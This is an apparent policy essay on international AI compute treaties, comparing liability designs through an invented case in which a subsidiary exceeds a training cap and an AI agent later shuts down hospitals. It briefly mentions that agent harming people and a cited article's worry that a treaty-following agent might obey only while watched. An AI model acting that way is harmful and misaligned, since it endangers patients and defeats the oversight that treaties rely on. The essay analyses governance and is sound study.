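Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 calculations. A developer in country A sets up a subsidiary in country B. The subsidiary rents 40,000 AI chips in country C and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 calculations. Later, an AI agent running on the model shuts down hospitals in country D and causes $3 billion of damage. The subsidiary has $200 million in assets. The numbers are invented, and the countries are not the ones in the centrifuge rotor example.

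Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how fast a common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, works in training. At that speed, the run would pass the cap after about 29 days and finish after about 88, leaving about two months to stop it.

| Design | What an accuser must prove | Who pays for D's damage |
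|---|---|---|
| The state answers for its developers as for itself | The size of the run and its link to the state | The state |
| The state must legislate, license and inspect | A missing law or a poor control | The state, if its failure caused the damage |
| The state owes care and the firm bears the damage | Against the firm, that its model caused the damage; against the state, carelessness that led to it | The firm, as far as it can |
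| Market access depends on certified regulation | That the country's regulation falls below the standard | Nobody |
| The Security Council imposes national duties | A missing law or a poor control | In theory the state, if its failure caused the damage |

### The state as guarantor

Under a clause like the one in the Outer Space Treaty, the developer's run would count as a breach by its state on day 29, but the states could dispute which of them that was. A could say that the subsidiary belongs to B, B could say that it supplied only a registered address, and C could say that it supplied only a building and electricity. Drafters could avoid this by adapting the "launching State" rule for satellites, so that every state whose company orders the run, or whose territory hosts the computers, is responsible for it. D could then claim its whole loss from any of the three.

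D would still have to show that the breach caused the damage. The breach was the excess over the cap, so A might reply that a model trained with 10^26 calculations would have shut down the hospitals just as easily. If the treaty made states liable for any damage that their developers' models cause, as they are for damage from satellites that fall to the ground, D would not need to rebut that argument.

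The provider's usage records would show a run above the cap, which makes a guarantee less risky for C. But a customer could split the run among several providers in different countries, and then no single provider's records would show that the total exceeded the cap.

A government that guarantees its developers' compliance cannot deny legal responsibility for their breaches, so it would have to undermine the evidence, for instance by keeping foreign inspectors away from the provider's records. It could also leave the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a withdrawal period of four months, partly because builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time. If A gave notice when construction began, its developer could train without a limit as soon as the computers were ready.

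*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes something similar for AI agents that governments themselves use. Engineers would design the agents to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty, and an updated reading of the International Law Commission's Articles would attribute the agents' acts to the state that deployed them. The article leaves privately deployed agents for later, so its proposal would not help D. Its rule could also tempt a government to have a contractor deploy the agent instead. A treaty could require private developers to build in the same refusals, but a developer trying to evade the cap would use a different agent. The article also concedes that today's agents are probably too unreliable, and that an agent might obey the treaty only while somebody is watching.

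### The duty to legislate, license and inspect

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed draft treaty of this kind. The institute is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft caps a run at 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the cap in the example. No party may conduct a larger run or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Companies may keep their data centres, but governments must register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, and accept continuous checks on what the chips are doing. A run above 10^22 calculations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

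The draft's rules on research cover the case of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state answers for the part that happens in its own jurisdiction. The rules on training do not mention this case, but they lead to a similar result. The country where the chips are located would be in breach if it failed to check them, and the developer's home country would be in breach if it knowingly let the developer order the run. If the home country did not know about the run, the outcome would depend on the wording. "Not permit" suggests that a state must at least have tolerated the run to be in breach, but another article says that each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, with no mention of reasonable effort. A court might read that as a guarantee.

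Under the draft, anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not need to prove what the developer wanted the model for. By contrast, the question of the buyers' intentions would have complicated a claim against Belgium over the isopropanol.

The draft treaty is weakest against the United States and China, whose AI developers matter most. The two countries would form its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. A smaller country would have no such veto, so it would have to evade the treaty in the usual way, by passing the required law but hiring too few inspectors to enforce it.

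The remedies for a violation include closer monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. They do not include compensation, so D would have to rely on the general rules of state responsibility. A party may act against "a State or other actor", so it could bomb C's data centre over a private company's run without showing that C had done anything wrong. The ordinary rules on countermeasures would not allow that. The draft justifies the strikes as self-defence, but many governments would reject such a broad reading of that right.

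Other proposals would put someone besides the home state in charge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews plans published since 2023, most of which would regulate models trained with more than a set number of calculations, from 10^21 to 10^25 depending on the plan. Some plans would allow only a single international laboratory, and no private firm, to train the largest models. The paper itself proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes audit developers' models, security and management, and have the power to pause development. This would make a careless home government less dangerous, but that government could also cite the auditors' approval as an excuse if a model they had passed caused harm.

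### The firm bears the damage

Under the rule for seabed mining, D would sue the subsidiary and recover at most $200 million. To recover the other $2.8 billion from A, D would have to prove that A supervised its developers carelessly and that better supervision would have prevented the attack. If A's licensing was sound and the developer deceived A, A would owe nothing.

Drafters could close much of this gap by making the parent company liable for its subsidiaries and requiring it to carry insurance. Governments did something like this for nuclear power in the Vienna Convention of 1963, which makes a reactor's operator liable for nuclear damage regardless of fault and requires it to carry insurance. If the insurance falls short, the state makes up the difference up to a fixed limit. An insurer would also have a commercial reason to inspect the developer. But insurance works only for damage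 on the scale of D's, because no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

A government could evade the arrangement without openly breaking it. It could let developers train models through companies with almost no assets, set a very low limit on liability, or make it hard for foreign hospitals to sue in its courts. The treaty would have to forbid each of these separately.

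### Certifying each country's regulation

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes making trade depend on good regulation. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not firms, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The organisation could later make enforcing these bans a condition of certification, so a government that ignored them would risk facing the same restrictions. Developers would deal with their domestic regulators, which would protect their secrets from foreign inspectors.

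In the example, the organisation would ask whether C's regulators should have noticed 40,000 chips working for one customer for three months. If it decided they should have, C could lose its certificate. Although the plan to exceed the cap came from A, A would probably keep its certificate unless the standards covered subsidiaries abroad. D's hospitals would receive nothing, and the cost would fall on C's exporters, many of whom might have nothing to do with the data centre.

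The threat of losing market access should work well against a small country that sells to large ones. It is less credible against the United States, because other countries use American AI in many of their own products and a ban would hurt them too. The United States has also threatened tariffs in response to fines, which are far milder than a ban. A government could evade the system by passing good rules and not applying them, which would be harder for an auditor to detect than a missing law. It could also call the training run a military project, since the proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. They expect progress on governing military AI to be slower, and see civilian rules as a testing ground for it.

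### Duties from the Security Council

A Security Council resolution like 1540 would order every UN member to pass and enforce laws against runs above the cap. It would be most useful if C had never joined the treaty. C would have broken no promise by hosting the run, but the Council's order would still bind it, and it could not withdraw. To claim for its losses, D would have to show that C's laws or controls were missing or poor.

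A government could easily evade a Security Council resolution on AI developers by reporting its new laws to a committee and not enforcing them. Each of the Council's five permanent members could also veto any penalty, or the resolution itself. The United States and China both have a veto, so the resolution would probably pass only if it demanded more of other countries than of American and Chinese developers.

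### Telling a company's breach from a government's

Whether A's government knew about the run matters a great deal if A promised only to take care, but not if A guaranteed its developers' compliance. Whether the government knew also affects what D may lawfully do in response.

Research on verification has concentrated on detecting breaches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments will be involved in the largest AI projects. It describes the United States and China checking on each other, but adds that the same methods could be used on companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for checks that would work against a state determined to hide a violation. Its proposals include devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and power meters that show whether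 the chips did more work than their owner declared. Such devices might reveal a run of 3 × 10^26 calculations in C, but they would not show who in A had approved it.

The best evidence of what A's officials knew may be how A responds to a warning. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that discovers an illegal run must report and halt it. A party accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Executive Council calls for an inspection. A government whose developer deceived it has good reason to meet these deadlines, while one that backed the run will want to delay. Baker and colleagues note that refusal to cooperate can be taken as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can also make refusal a violation in itself. Under such a treaty, an accuser would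 not have to prove what A's officials knew.

But a guilty government could also lose little by cooperating. If A stopped the run on day 60, the training would already have used twice the permitted calculations, and A's intelligence service could keep a copy of the unfinished model. A duty to report and halt would therefore also need to cover every copy of the model.

Employees could also help by reporting violations, though Baker and colleagues warn that this depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. An engineer who reports a run that the company has hidden from its own government can expect that government's protection. If the government prosecutes the engineer, that suggests it knew about the run, although it might only be protecting trade secrets. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes retaliation against such a witness a violation and requires parties to offer asylum.

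### How far the comparison with weapons suppliers holds

Few companies train frontier models, so a government can know its developers by name. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff between them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in AI chips. The Khan network, by contrast, bought parts from small workshops that few officials had heard of. A court could therefore reasonably expect more of a government with frontier developers than of Malaysia in 2003. The small number of companies also makes frontier training more like the space launches of the 1960s, which governments were willing to guarantee, than like the trade in machine tools.

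Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. C could hardly deny knowing about a building with 40,000, but it could still deny knowing what the chips were doing. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

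Better methods also make any cap on calculations less effective over time. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the calculations needed to reach a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. If that is right, the developer in the example could have waited a year and trained an equally capable model within the cap. Scher and colleagues propose lowering the cap when necessary and banning research that makes training more efficient. States would then have to answer for what individual scientists work on. This is much harder to check than a data centre, and the draft would check it partly by interviewing researchers.

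Models are also much easier to copy than centrifuges. Libya could hand over its centrifuge parts, but no government can recover a model's files once they have spread. This strengthens the case for duties that a state can breach before a training run begins, such as licensing developers and registering chips.

The largest difference is that the home state usually wants what its developers make. West Germany had no use for Libya's mustard gas, but A's government would probably like the new model for its armed forces and its economy. The AI case is therefore closer to China's missile sales to Pakistan than to the German exports to Rabta. This motive would give other governments reason to doubt a claim by A that its developer had acted alone, but it would not prove that A gave instructions or had effective control. It would also make A slower to inspect the developer. Finke expects the great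 powers to comply with a cap mainly to protect their reputations, which may not be enough if a government believes that a rival is cheating. A cap that also bound governments' own laboratories would weaken the motive, because A could not lawfully train such a model for its armed forces.
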